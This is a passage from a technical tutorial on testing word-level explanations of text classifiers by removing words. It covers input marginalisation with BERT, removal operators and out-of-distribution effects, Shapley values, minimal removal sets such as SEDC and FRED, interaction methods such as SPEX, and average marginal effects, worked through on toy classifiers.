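With the same classifier throughout, weighting the replacements by context gives q = 0.5 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119 + 0.2 × 0.047 = 0.486 and a prediction difference of 0.395. Weighting them by frequency gives q = 0.174 and a difference of 0.707. Deleting the word gives a difference of 0.762.

Kim and colleagues report log-odds, averaging the probabilities before converting them. The difference in context is then 2.06 in natural log-odds. Averaging the three log-odds directly would give 2.2, so a report should state which step comes first.

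### Likely replacements that mean the same

The context weights favour "superb" because "wonderful" suggests praise. But "superb" has exactly the same effect on this classifier as "excellent", so a likely replacement hides the effect of the original word.

The most likely replacement is often the original word itself. Kim and colleagues sum over the whole vocabulary, which includes it. On the probability scale, the prediction difference therefore equals:

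(1 − P(original word)) × (f(x) − average output over the other words)

If BERT gave "excellent" a probability of 0.5 and the other three words shared the rest in the same proportions as before, the difference would fall from 0.395 to 0.198. A word that BERT could predict with near certainty would score close to 0, even if the classifier responds to it strongly.

Their own example shows both the benefit and the risk of marginalisation. A classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a probability of 0.979 for "positive". Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowers this to 0.890, a surprisingly large effect for a comma. Replacing it with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it reduces the average by only about 0.001. Marginalisation removes the suspicious effect of the comma, but it would also remove the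 effect of an important word if the context made that word easy to predict.

Scores from input marginalisation are best read as comparisons. In one negative review, "bit" softens "disappointing", and the method gave "bit" a negative score for the class "negative". Kim and colleagues explain this by comparing "bit" with more assertive words such as "very". Replacing "bit" with the padding token did not show this effect.

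### How well marginalisation worked, and its cost

Kim and colleagues tested marginalisation in 2020 on classifiers that were weak by later standards. The best, based on BERT, classified 86% of film-review sentences correctly. The researchers ranked the words in each sentence by score, then replaced up to 20% of the tokens, highest-scoring first, with words sampled from BERT. A good ranking should make the predicted probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. Over 700 sentences, the area was 0.497 for marginalisation, 0.517 for the unknown token and 0.528 for the padding token. The gap is small, and the test favours marginalisation because both draw replacements from the same kind of model.

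They also compared the scores with sentiment tags that human annotators had given to individual words. Neutral words scored 0.053 on average with marginalisation and 0.175 with the padding token. This comparison is partly a test of plausibility. Some of the improvement may also come from the marginalisation formula, because it gives any predictable word a low score, and many neutral words, such as articles and commas, are easy to predict.

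In another experiment, Kim and colleagues changed only the source of the weights. Equal weights for all 30,522 tokens failed to give a sensible explanation, and weights based on frequency were only slightly better. BERT's weights highlighted sentiment words, but also gave "film" and "movie" scores of 0.256 and 0.631. Training BERT further on film reviews lowered those scores to 0.007 and 0.321, which Kim and colleagues regard as more accurate. The classifier had not changed, so a marginalised score depends on the replacement model as well as the classifier.

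Full marginalisation requires 30,522 runs of the classifier for each token. Leaving out candidates with a probability below 0.00001 cut this to 791 on average, and the scores still correlated at 0.9999 with the full version. Raising the threshold to 0.001 left 33 candidates, and the correlation was 0.993. At that threshold, a text of 20 tokens takes about 660 runs, compared with 20 for deletion. Hase and colleagues drew only 10 random samples per text, but marginalisation was still over ten times slower than the other operators.

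### The out-of-distribution objection

Most altered texts are out-of-distribution. Kim and colleagues argue that neural networks tend to be less confident on such inputs, so removing almost any word lowers the output and makes unimportant words look important.

Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *Sentence-Based Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, measured how unusual texts become for BERT when words or sentences are removed. From 10,000 Wikipedia passages, they removed either one random sentence or the same number of random words. They compared BERT's internal representations before and after using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one cloud of points has to move to turn into another. The distance was 8.6 for words and 4.1 for sentences. Even with only five words missing, a simple classifier could tell altered passages from originals much more easily than when a whole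 sentence was missing. They recommend explaining predictions by sentences, but this doesn't help check a claim about a word. A shift in internal representations also doesn't prove that the final output is misleading.

Hase and colleagues reject one common form of the objection, that nobody can tell whether a drop in performance comes from the lost information or from the strangeness of the input. They argue that there is no ambiguity for a particular trained model, because replacing the word changed that model's output. A different model, trained on such inputs, might have produced a different output, but that doesn't change what caused this one's.

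They object instead that the scores are "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey something other than what people expect. People expect a word's score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs that never occurred in training, the output may depend largely on chance factors such as the random numbers used to start training.

Their illustration is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask token, so every score is f(word) − f(mask), and nothing in the training data determines f(mask). If f("fine") is 0.8 and f(mask) is 0.5, "fine" scores 0.3. If another training run produces the same f("fine") but an f(mask) of 0.9, "fine" scores −0.1. In this example, the change in f(mask) can flip the signs of scores but not change the order of the words, because every score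 subtracts the same number.

The objection limits what a prediction difference can show, but the difference itself is still correct. Masking a word is a fair test of an explanation that predicts the effect of masking it. But if the explanation is about how the model handles ordinary text, a difference measured on strange text is weaker evidence against it.

### Which operator disturbs a model least

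Hase and colleagues compared the operators on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, training ten of each on two datasets. With each operator, they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. All the operators removed the same share of tokens, so the researchers attributed differences in accuracy to how unusual each operator's texts were.

Attention masking and mask tokens did best, and the better of the two beat the next operator by up to 5.5 percentage points. Zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking. Marginalisation, the operator designed to avoid strange inputs, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator.

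This last result is less damaging than it looks. A text with half its words replaced can be natural and still contain evidence for a different class, so the prediction can change even if the text isn't strange. According to the supplement, Hase and colleagues also used only one random selection of tokens for marginalisation, to save time. For the other operators they took the majority prediction over ten selections, which is usually more stable. The experiment also removed at least a fifth of each text, whereas an ordinary prediction difference removes one word.

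### Training the model on masked text

If the problem is that the model has never seen masked text, one remedy is to train it on such text. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens kept. They call this counterfactual training. It made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing tokens and almost eliminated the differences between operators. Accuracy on complete texts fell by about 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

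On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, Hase and colleagues used a random search to find the words whose removal lowered a model's confidence most. Removing them lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points in the ordinary models and 31.6 in the retrained ones. The researchers conclude that strange inputs had inflated the larger figure. This is probably part of the reason for the difference, but the retrained models had also been trained to predict the answer from fragments. They may have learned to rely on more of the text, so that removing a few words really does affect their predictions less.

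Retraining also doesn't help anyone who has to check a classifier already in use, since the retrained classifier is a new model. Steerling-8B, the model of Madsen and colleagues, doesn't need retraining. The share of masked tokens in its pretraining texts can range from none to all, so some texts have just one masked word. Hase and colleagues trained only on complete texts and on copies with at most half of the tokens left.

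### Counterfactual text for autoregressive models

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, looked for a remedy that works for autoregressive models without retraining them. They trained a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. To test an attribution method, they blanked out the 10% of tokens it ranked highest and had the editor fill the gaps to change the classifier's prediction. If the prediction stayed the same, they blanked out another 10%, up to half of the text. The fewer tokens the editor needed to replace to change the prediction, the better they rated the attribution method.

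They first checked how unusual the altered texts were for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. One was fine-tuned on the task and the other was a general instruction-following version. An altered text counted as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the share of out-of-distribution texts among the altered film-review sentences, as a range over three attribution methods.

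| Way of altering the text | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Unknown token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Attention masking | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Editor models | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

About 1% of ordinary sentences would also count as out-of-distribution, so most of the edited texts were hardly more unusual than real ones. For the instruction-following model, however, nearly every text with unknown or mask tokens was unusual. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain the low figures for the fine-tuned model by noting that fine-tuning tends to make a model less sensitive to odd language, so these figures don't necessarily mean the texts were normal.

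The choice of operator also affected which attribution method ranked highest. For the fine-tuned model, the method rankings agreed well across operators. For the instruction-following model, only the rankings from the three editors agreed with one another.

Unlike removal, however, editing shows whether rewriting the chosen positions can change the prediction, not how much the original words contributed. The editor picks words that push towards the other label, so it can flip a prediction by replacing an unimportant word with "terrible". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier.

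### Operator gaps and random words

By 2026, research had shifted from looking for the right operator to measuring how much the choice of operator matters. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested explanations of seven language models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, LFM2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, DeepSeek and two versions of Llama 3. The models classified the sentiment of short and long film reviews, the relation between two sentences, and the topic of news items, with 500 examples for each task. Basu and Chakraborty took one set of attribution scores from the model's attention weights and another from gradients.

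Their test keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removes the rest, and calculates how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (output on kept tokens − output on empty text) / (output on full text − output on empty text)

In their example, a model gives a review with the words "gorgeous, witty, seductive" a probability of 0.78, and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, so retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79. This number alone doesn't show whether the explanation is good, because two other words might have retained as much. They therefore repeat the calculation for 50 random selections of the same size. If the explanation's words have higher retention than 46 of these selections, its win rate is 92%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

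The test also gives a p-value, the probability that a random selection would do at least this well:

p = (1 + number of random selections that do at least as well) / (50 + 1)

For 46 wins, p is 5/51, or about 0.10, so even a 92% win rate on one text is not conclusive. The results below are averages over many texts.

Basu and Chakraborty ran all their experiments with two ways of replacing removed words. Deletion leaves only the kept tokens, while retrieval infill fills the gaps with stretches of text from other examples, after filtering out words that give away a label. The largest gap between the two was 44 percentage points, for the smaller Llama model on sentence pairs, where attention scores had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. Gradient scores for the same model and task had win rates of 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with infill, so a researcher would slightly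 prefer attention after testing only with deletion but reject it after testing only with infill.

Such a gap is unusual. Attention scores had a higher win rate with deletion than with infill in 14 of the 21 combinations of model and task with short texts, and the median advantage of deletion was 1.7 points. The next largest gap was 11 points. On long reviews, the win rate was higher with infill for four of the seven models, by more than 20 points for both Llama models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it severely, while infill preserves its length.

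Random selections of words are treated the same way as the explanation's words, so comparing against them is meant to cancel the effects of strange text. The 44-point gap shows that some of these effects remain. Infill isn't neutral either, because mixing a few words of one review with pieces of others produces strange text.

Under deletion, the explanations did worse than random in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In some reviews, the gradient scores were high for "a" and low for the adjectives. In four such cases that Basu and Chakraborty examined, the win rate was 0% with both operators. Most of the 18 failures were much milder, with six within three points of 50% and only two below 40%. Ties also count as losses, which lowers win rates slightly. It is fairer to say that many of these explanations were no better than random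 and a few were clearly worse.

In other languages, some results were extreme and stable across operators. On French reviews, attention scores for GPT-2 had win rates of 15.8% with deletion and 23.9% with infill, while those for the larger Llama model had win rates of 80.8% and 81.8%. Agreement between operators is better evidence than a high score from one, though two operators can share a weakness.

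Mask tokens were used only in a small test of GPT-2 on 100 sentences. The win rate of attention scores was 59.8% when words were deleted but 12.9% when they were replaced with the unknown token. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the drop to meaningless outputs. Ties may also have contributed, because a model that returned the same output for every masked text would produce a win rate of 0%.

### Choosing operators for a check

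A report should name the operator used to "remove" a word, because the prediction difference depends on it. The first operator used should match the explanation's claim. For example, LIME's usual scores for text come from copies with words deleted, so deletion tests what those scores predict. For a claim about ordinary text, sampled replacements are a closer match, provided that someone checks them for synonyms.

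A second operator with different side effects shows how far the result depends on the first. For a classifier built on BERT, deletion and a mask token work well together, because deletion shifts the positions of later words and the mask token doesn't. For an autoregressive model trained without mask tokens, deletion and replacement are a better choice. If deleting "was" lowers the output by 0.2 and replacing it with "seemed" lowers it by 0.01, broken grammar is the more likely cause of the larger drop. If both operators give a large difference with the same sign, the model probably responds to the word.

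Leave-one-out already gives a difference for every word, so comparing with random words needs no extra computation. ICE tested groups of words that stay in the text, but the same comparison works for a single removed word. In a text of 20 words, a randomly chosen word has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest difference, so one success is weak evidence. If an explanation's top word has the largest difference in 40 out of 100 such texts, the figure to compare it with is the 5 or so expected from random choice.

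## Removing several words at once

Removing one word at a time gives "excellent" and "superb" a score of 0 each in the toy review, although the classifier would label the review negative if both were removed. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko acknowledged this limitation in 2008. In their Boolean example, where class C requires A1 to be 1 and A2 to equal A3, the case (0, 0, 1, 0) fails both conditions, so changing any one attribute still leaves a condition unmet. A classifier that has learned the formula gives C a probability of 0 whichever single attribute is missing, so every attribute scores 0. If A1 and A2 are both missing, one of their four possible combinations satisfies the formula, and the probability of C rises to 0.25.

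### Joint differences and interactions

The opposite pattern is conjunction, where the output depends on both words being present. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a message contains both "never" and "again", and 0 otherwise. Removing either word from such a message lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each word has a prediction difference of 1. Both differences are correct, but they add up to 2, while removing both words lowers the output by only 1.

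Removing the words together shows which pattern is present:

joint prediction difference = f(x) − f(x without the set of words)

The interaction of two words is the part of the joint difference that the single differences don't account for:

interaction = joint difference − difference for word 1 − difference for word 2

A third classifier, with invented outputs, is a less clear-cut case. It gives "The food was not bad" a probability of 0.70 for "positive". The probability is 0.10 without "not", 0.40 without "bad" and 0.50 if both are removed.

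| Words | Difference for word 1 | Difference for word 2 | Joint difference | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent", "superb" | 0 | 0 | 0.684 | 0.684 |
| "never", "again" | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| "not", "bad" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.70 |

For words that support the class, a positive interaction is a sign that the words are redundant, and a negative one that they work together. "Bad" has a positive score here because it gives "not" something to negate. The two single differences add up to a fall of 0.90, which would take the probability from 0.70 to an impossible −0.20.

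*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. Masking "never" turns the sentiment score from positive to negative, so a positive score for that word is right for this sentence. However, this does not show that the classifier treats "never" as praise in general.

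Interactions also depend on the scale. In the shorter review "Excellent food, slow service", the toy classifier's differences in log-odds are 4 for "excellent", −1 for "slow" and 3 for both together, so the interaction is 0. In probability, the differences are 0.684, −0.150 and 0.612, so the interaction is 0.078. The classifier's formula adds the two words' effects in log-odds, so the interaction in probability comes entirely from the sigmoid.

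### The number of subsets

A text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 256 for the eight-word toy review and more than a million for a text of 20 words. Testing only pairs takes far fewer predictions, since the toy review has 28 pairs and a text of 500 different words has 124,750. But testing pairs can miss redundancy among three words. If the toy review also contained "wonderful", and the classifier treated it like the other two words of praise, removing any two of the three would not change the prediction.

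Researchers have avoided testing every subset of words either by averaging each word's contribution over a sample of subsets or by searching for one small set whose removal changes the model's output.

### Shapley values

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) took the averaging approach in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. They began with the flaw in the 2008 method, which Kononenko had helped develop, and illustrated it with the expression (1 OR 1), which stays 1 if either value alone is hidden.

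Their solution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For text, the players are the words, and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S remain. The Shapley value of word i is:

φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × (v(S with i) − v(S))

The sum runs over all subsets S of the other words, and s is the number of words in S. The weights make the Shapley value equal to the average change in the output when word i is added, over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time to an empty text.

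In the toy review, only three words ever affect the output, so the others score 0 and can be ignored. The three words can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | "excellent" | "superb" | "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent, superb, slow | 0.762 | 0 | −0.150 |
| excellent, slow, superb | 0.762 | 0 | −0.150 |
| superb, excellent, slow | 0 | 0.762 | −0.150 |
| superb, slow, excellent | 0 | 0.762 | −0.150 |
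| slow, excellent, superb | 0.684 | 0 | −0.072 |
| slow, superb, excellent | 0 | 0.684 | −0.072 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.368** | **0.368** | **−0.124** |

Whichever word of praise is added first gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders divides that credit equally among the words of praise. The three values add up to 0.612, which is the output on the full review (0.731) minus the output on an empty text (0.119).

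The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total among the words that has four properties. The values add up to the total. Two words that have the same effect in every subset get equal values, and a word that never has an effect gets 0. If two games are added together, each word's value in the combined game is the sum of its values in the two games.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko also explain the calculation using interactions. In (1 OR 1), a hidden value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected result is 3/4 when both are hidden and 1 when at least one is known. Revealing either value adds 1/4, and revealing both also adds only 1/4, so their interaction is −1/4. Each value gets its own 1/4 plus half of the interaction, for a total of 1/8. The interaction between redundant values is negative here because the calculation starts from an empty case and measures what the values add, but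 it would be positive if measured by removing words from a complete text.

### The cost of Shapley values

Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid the exponential computation by sampling. For each sample, they draw a random order of the attributes and run the model twice, once with the attribute and once without it. In both runs, they keep the attributes that come earlier in the order and take the values of later ones from a randomly chosen case. The estimate is the average difference between the two runs.

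In the worst case, about 65,000 samples per attribute are enough for 99% of the estimates to be within 0.01 of the true value. Each sample takes two runs of the model, so this means 130,000 runs per attribute, or 2.6 million for a text of 20 words. The number of samples needed is proportional to the variance of the differences, and on the 23 datasets tested this variance was always less than half of the worst case. About 1,000 samples per attribute gave a fairly low error.

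They tested eight kinds of classifier, and most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop. The exception was a heart-rhythm dataset with 279 attributes, where a single explanation could take over an hour. None of the datasets consisted of text. The accuracy tests compared the sampled values with exact Shapley values, so they show that sampling works but don't establish that Shapley values are the right explanation.

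### What a Shapley value does not predict

A Shapley value, unlike a prediction difference, is a word's share of the total difference between the predictions for the complete text and an empty one. "Excellent" has a prediction difference of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.368, and both are correct. For "slow", the Shapley value is closer to zero than the prediction difference of −0.150, because it also includes the word's effect in texts without praise, where that effect is smaller.

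Shapley values also don't reliably predict the effect of removing several words at once. The values for "excellent" and "superb" add up to 0.736, but removing both words lowers the probability by 0.684. The sum is guaranteed to equal the change in probability only when every word is removed.

Shapley values can hide the difference between redundancy and conjunction. Suppose one classifier returns 1 if a text contains either of two words, and another returns 1 only if it contains both. On a text with both words, each word has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both classifiers. The single difference for each word is 0 in the first classifier and 1 in the second. A user who wants to know whether deleting one word would change the decision needs the single differences.

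The removal operator also matters more for Shapley values. In a random order, a word is equally likely to take any position, so about half of the comparisons use texts with fewer than half of the words. Many of these fragments will be out of distribution, even if the text with one word missing is not. The fairest way to test claimed Shapley values is to re-estimate them from new random orders with the same removal operator.

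### Minimal removal sets

Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, objected that a long list of scores doesn't tell a user which combination of words led to a decision. They proposed a different kind of explanation, a set of words that meets three conditions:

- All the words occur in the document.
- Removing every occurrence of all of them changes the predicted class.
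- Removing only some of them does not.

The toy review has only one minimal removal set, which consists of "excellent" and "superb". In the conjunction example, "never" and "again" are each a minimal removal set, because removing either word is enough. A minimal removal set therefore may not include every word the model relies on.

Trying every combination is too slow for most documents. A document with 100 different words has about 75 million sets of five. Martens and Provost use a search algorithm called SEDC instead:

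1. Remove each word separately and record the class and the score. Any word that changes the class is an explanation.
2. From the words or sets that did not change the class, pick the one whose removal moved the score furthest towards a change.
3. Combine it with each remaining word in turn and test the new sets.
4. Skip any set that contains an explanation already found.
5. Repeat from step 2 up to a fixed limit, 30 rounds by default.

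For a linear classifier, the smallest explanation SEDC finds is guaranteed to be the smallest possible, because the search removes the words with the largest contributions first. This guarantee doesn't hold for nonlinear classifiers, and redundancy can leave the search without guidance. In the toy review, removing any one of "excellent", "superb" or "food" leaves the score unchanged. If the search starts with "food", it may arrive at "food, excellent, superb", a set whose removal changes the class but which isn't minimal. Martens and Provost describe an extra step that would prune "food" from such a set, though they never needed it in their experiments.

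### Tests on web pages and news

Their main test used 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, from a company that helps advertisers avoid such pages. The vocabulary had 73,730 words. They trained a linear and a nonlinear support vector machine, which classified 96.2% and 93.3% of the test pages correctly. They allowed up to 30 words per explanation.

| | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier |
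|---|---|---|
| Pages with an explanation | 84% | 82% |
| Average words in the smallest explanation | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| Average time to the first explanation | 3 seconds | 169 seconds |

Most of the extra time came from the nonlinear classifier, which was slower to run. A further search for smaller sets shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations, each by one word, and took up to two hours per explanation. Pages often had many different explanations, which Martens and Provost took as a sign of substantial redundancy.

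The explanations were useful for finding errors. The linear classifier wrongly flagged one page as adult, and removing the words "welcome", "searches", "jpg", "investments", "index", "fund" and "domain" changed its class. "Welcome" was a strong sign of adult content in the training data because many adult sites open with a welcome page that asks for the visitor's age. Wrongly flagged pages also had shorter explanations than correctly flagged ones, with an average of 9.2 words compared with 15.3.

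On a collection of about 20,000 newsgroup posts, the sets were much smaller. With sets limited to 10 words, SEDC explained between 82% and 98% of the posts, depending on the topic and the classifier. The smallest sets averaged between 1.8 and 3.3 words. A classifier put one post about medicine in the wrong category because of the single word "atheist".

These tests measure the speed of the search and the size of the sets. They can't show that an explanation is wrong, because every set changes the class by definition. Each set also contains only enough words to cross the threshold. Removing the seven words from the investment page lowered its score from 0.467 to −0.002, just below the threshold of 0, so much evidence for the wrong class may have remained. Comparing the sets with random sets of the same size, as in ICE, would help here too.

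### FRED

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, introduced FRED, which looks for a small set of words whose absence lowers the output by a chosen fraction. The class doesn't have to change. FRED makes about 3,000 copies of the text and replaces each word in each copy with a probability of 0.5. The replacement is either a mask token or a random word with the same part of speech and, if the original word expresses a sentiment, the opposite sentiment. The drop for a set of words is then:

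drop = average output over all copies − average output over copies in which the whole set is replaced

FRED tries single words first, then pairs, and so on up to ten words. It stops at the first size where the largest drop reaches a threshold, which is 15% of the average output by default.

In the toy review, the average output over masked copies is 0.625, so the default threshold is 0.094. The drop for "excellent" alone is 0.181, because "superb" is also missing from half of the copies without "excellent". FRED would therefore return only one of the two words of praise, although removing it from the actual review changes nothing. With a threshold of 50%, one word would not be enough, and FRED would return both, with a drop of 0.542. FRED measures these drops on heavily altered copies of the text, so a user who wants to know how a set affects the original text should remove the set from it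 and rerun the model.

The default of 3,000 copies also gives weak estimates for large sets. All the words of a ten-word set are missing from only 1 in 1,024 copies, or about three of the 3,000.

Lopardo and colleagues prove that FRED behaves sensibly on simple classifiers. With a linear classifier, it picks the words that contribute most to the prediction. If a classifier requires several words to be present, FRED returns only the one that occurs least often, because removing that word is the quickest way to change the output.

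One comparison of FRED with other methods removed each method's chosen words from the text and measured the fall in the model's confidence, which is a joint prediction difference. The other methods included SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The table shows the results for a RoBERTa classifier. On the restaurant reviews, every method removed about 13% of the words.

| Method | Fall in confidence, restaurant reviews | Fall in confidence, film reviews | Words removed, film reviews |
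|---|---|---|---|
| FRED, mask token | 0.548 | 0.249 | 6.9% |
| FRED, opposite sentiment | 0.542 | 0.209 | 3.8% |
| Anchors | 0.538 | 0.228 | 3.7% |
| LIME | 0.528 | 0.219 | 3.8% |
| SHAP | 0.323 | 0.149 | 3.8% |

The table gives only weak support for Lopardo and colleagues' conclusion that FRED's explanations are significantly more faithful. On the restaurant reviews, FRED, Anchors and LIME differ by at most 0.02, while the standard deviation between reviews is about 0.5. On the film reviews, the mask version of FRED did best but removed almost twice as many words, and the other version did worse than both Anchors and LIME. SHAP's figures are low partly because the test rewards methods that choose words for their joint effect.

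### Interactions in language models

Methods that calculate every interaction up to a given size stop being practical at around 20 inputs. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, extends the search to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It writes the model's output on a masked text as a sum with one coefficient for each set of words:

f(masked text) = Σ ± F(set)

The sign of each term depends on whether the number of masked words in its set is odd or even. If nearly all the terms' coefficients are close to zero, a carefully designed series of masks can locate the large ones without testing every set. For a text of 100 words, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five words, although there are about 79 million possible sets of that size or smaller.

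This still takes a lot of compute for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs by a factor of about ten. They had noticed that large interactions are usually hierarchical, so if three words interact strongly, the pairs among them tend to as well. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked texts, fits a series of small decision trees to the outputs and reads the interactions off the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of trees.

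Butler and colleagues tested each explanation by using it to predict which words would change the output most if removed together, and then running the model without those words. The tests covered film reviews, two question-answering tasks with Llama models and a task with captioned images. Removing the inputs that ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by a linear fit, which gives each input a single score. This test provides better evidence for an explanation than a close fit to the outputs does, because it checks a specific prediction about a joint removal.

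The removal test used 8 × n × log₂ n masked texts to explain one input of n words, or about 16,000 model runs for a 256-word review. Its random masks hide about half of the words on average, so an explanation can predict the model's outputs on these fragments well but still be wrong about the effect of removing two words from the complete text.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) adds to the evidence that few interactions matter, reporting that only a small fraction of those it measured in language models were large. It suggests reducing computation by treating longer stretches of text as single inputs, or by using the Sparse Möbius Transform, an algorithm that needs an amount of computation that depends on the number of large interactions. Kang and colleagues had found this algorithm unreliable in practice because it amplifies noise in the model's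 outputs. Using longer stretches avoids this problem but does not show which words within a stretch interact.

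## A word's marginal effect over many documents

Prediction differences and minimal removal sets describe how a model handles one text. Finding out how a classifier treats "excellent" in general requires measuring the word's effect in many documents and summarising the results. Statisticians have a similar task when they interpret nonlinear models, and they usually use the average marginal effect.

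### From coefficients to effects on probability

In a linear regression, raising an input by one unit changes the prediction by that input's coefficient, whatever the other inputs are. A logistic regression passes a linear score through the sigmoid, so the coefficient is the change in the log-odds, not the probability. Likewise, in the toy classifier of restaurant reviews, "excellent" adds 4 to the log-odds of any review without "superb".

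Analysts therefore convert the coefficient β into an effect on the probability p. They use either a derivative or a finite difference:

- derivative: β × p(1 − p)
- finite difference: f(x with the input changed) − f(x)

*A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (2025) explains that economists and political scientists often use "marginal effect" to mean the derivative. Statisticians also use "marginal" to mean averaged over the other variables. An average marginal effect involves both senses, because it is the effect of changing one input, averaged over many cases.

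The derivative is the slope at a single point, so it suits inputs that can change by a tiny amount, such as a price, but a word is either present or absent. Suppose the presence of "excellent" could vary continuously from 0 to 1 in a review whose only other relevant word is "slow". The derivative would be 0.181 at the start and 0.786 at the end, while the finite difference is exactly the actual change in probability, 0.684. In a review with no other relevant words, the derivative would be 0.420 at both ends, while the finite difference is again the actual change, 0.762.

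Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, give another reason to avoid derivatives. The output of a decision tree or random forest is constant except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, even with respect to inputs that the model relies on.

A neural text model usually has no input that records a word's presence as a number. It receives the word's embedding, so the derivative becomes a gradient with one slope for each number in the embedding. To turn the slopes into a single score, an analyst can multiply each one by a proposed change and add up the results:

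approximate change in output = Σ slope × (new number − old number)

If the new numbers are all 0, the sum approximates the effect of a zero embedding. If they are another word's embedding, it approximates the effect of replacing the original word with that one. The approximation is good only for small changes, but the embeddings of two words may be far apart, with no word between them.

Gradients are easier to average in a bag-of-words model, whose input is a list of zeros and ones showing which words occur. *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (2016) averaged each word's gradient over many documents and built a linear classifier from these averages, one per word. The classifier made the same decision as the original model on 24,907 of 25,000 test texts, or 99.6%. Matching decisions doesn't show that the averages predict changes in probability, and the result is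 weak evidence about models that read words in order.

### Forward marginal effects

Scholbeck and colleagues recommend the finite difference, which they call the forward marginal effect. For an input x_j and a step h, with all other inputs fixed, it is:

forward marginal effect = f(x with x_j + h) − f(x)

For a categorical input, the change replaces the observed category with a chosen one. A word's presence can be treated as a two-valued category, so the change either inserts the word or removes it. Removing it gives the prediction difference with its sign reversed, because the original output is now the one subtracted. The simplest way to avoid mixing signs in an average is to subtract the output without the word from the output with it in every document. Robnik-Šikonja and Štrumbelj (2014), in *Explaining Predictive Model Decisions*, define a feature's marginal effect in this order. *Exclusion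 and Inclusion* (2020), a method for text, uses the same comparison and likens the sign of a word's effect to that of a regression coefficient.

The definition also covers changing several inputs at once, with a step added to each. For words, one change can combine insertions and removals. For example, a toy review contains "slow" but no praise. Inserting "excellent" raises the probability by 0.684, and removing "slow" raises it by 0.072. Doing both raises it from 0.047 to 0.881, an effect of 0.833, which is more than the sum of the two separate effects.

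A difference between two endpoints doesn't reveal what happens between them. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a non-linearity measure, which compares the model's output along the path with a straight line between the endpoints:

non-linearity measure = 1 − (squared deviation from the line / squared deviation from the mean output)

Both deviations are integrals along the path. A value of 1 means the output changes in a straight line, and 0 means the line describes the output no better than the output's mean does. For the function f(x) = x², a step from 0 to 1 has an effect of 1 and a measure of 0.625. A step from −1 to 1 has an effect of 0 and a measure of −5, because the output falls from 1 to 0 and then rises back to 1.

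This work concerns tabular data. Scholbeck and colleagues used simulated numbers and a table of Boston house prices. *fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023), which describes software for the method, uses bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The subtraction and averaging carry over easily to text, but the non-linearity measure doesn't, because a word is either absent or present, with nothing in between. Keeping the other inputs fixed is also harder in text, because deleting one word moves all the later ones.

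### Four toy documents

We can calculate the exact effect of "excellent" on the toy classifier for four short documents. Word order doesn't affect this classifier's output, so we write each document as a set of relevant words.

| Document | p with "excellent" | p without "excellent" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| {excellent, superb, slow} | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0 |
| {excellent, slow} | 0.731 | 0.047 | 0.684 |
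| {slow} | 0.731 | 0.047 | 0.684 |
| {} | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.762 |

The average marginal effect is 0.532 over all four documents, 0.342 over the two that contain "excellent", and 0.723 over the two that don't. The averages also differ in log-odds, where they are 3, 2 and 4, respectively.

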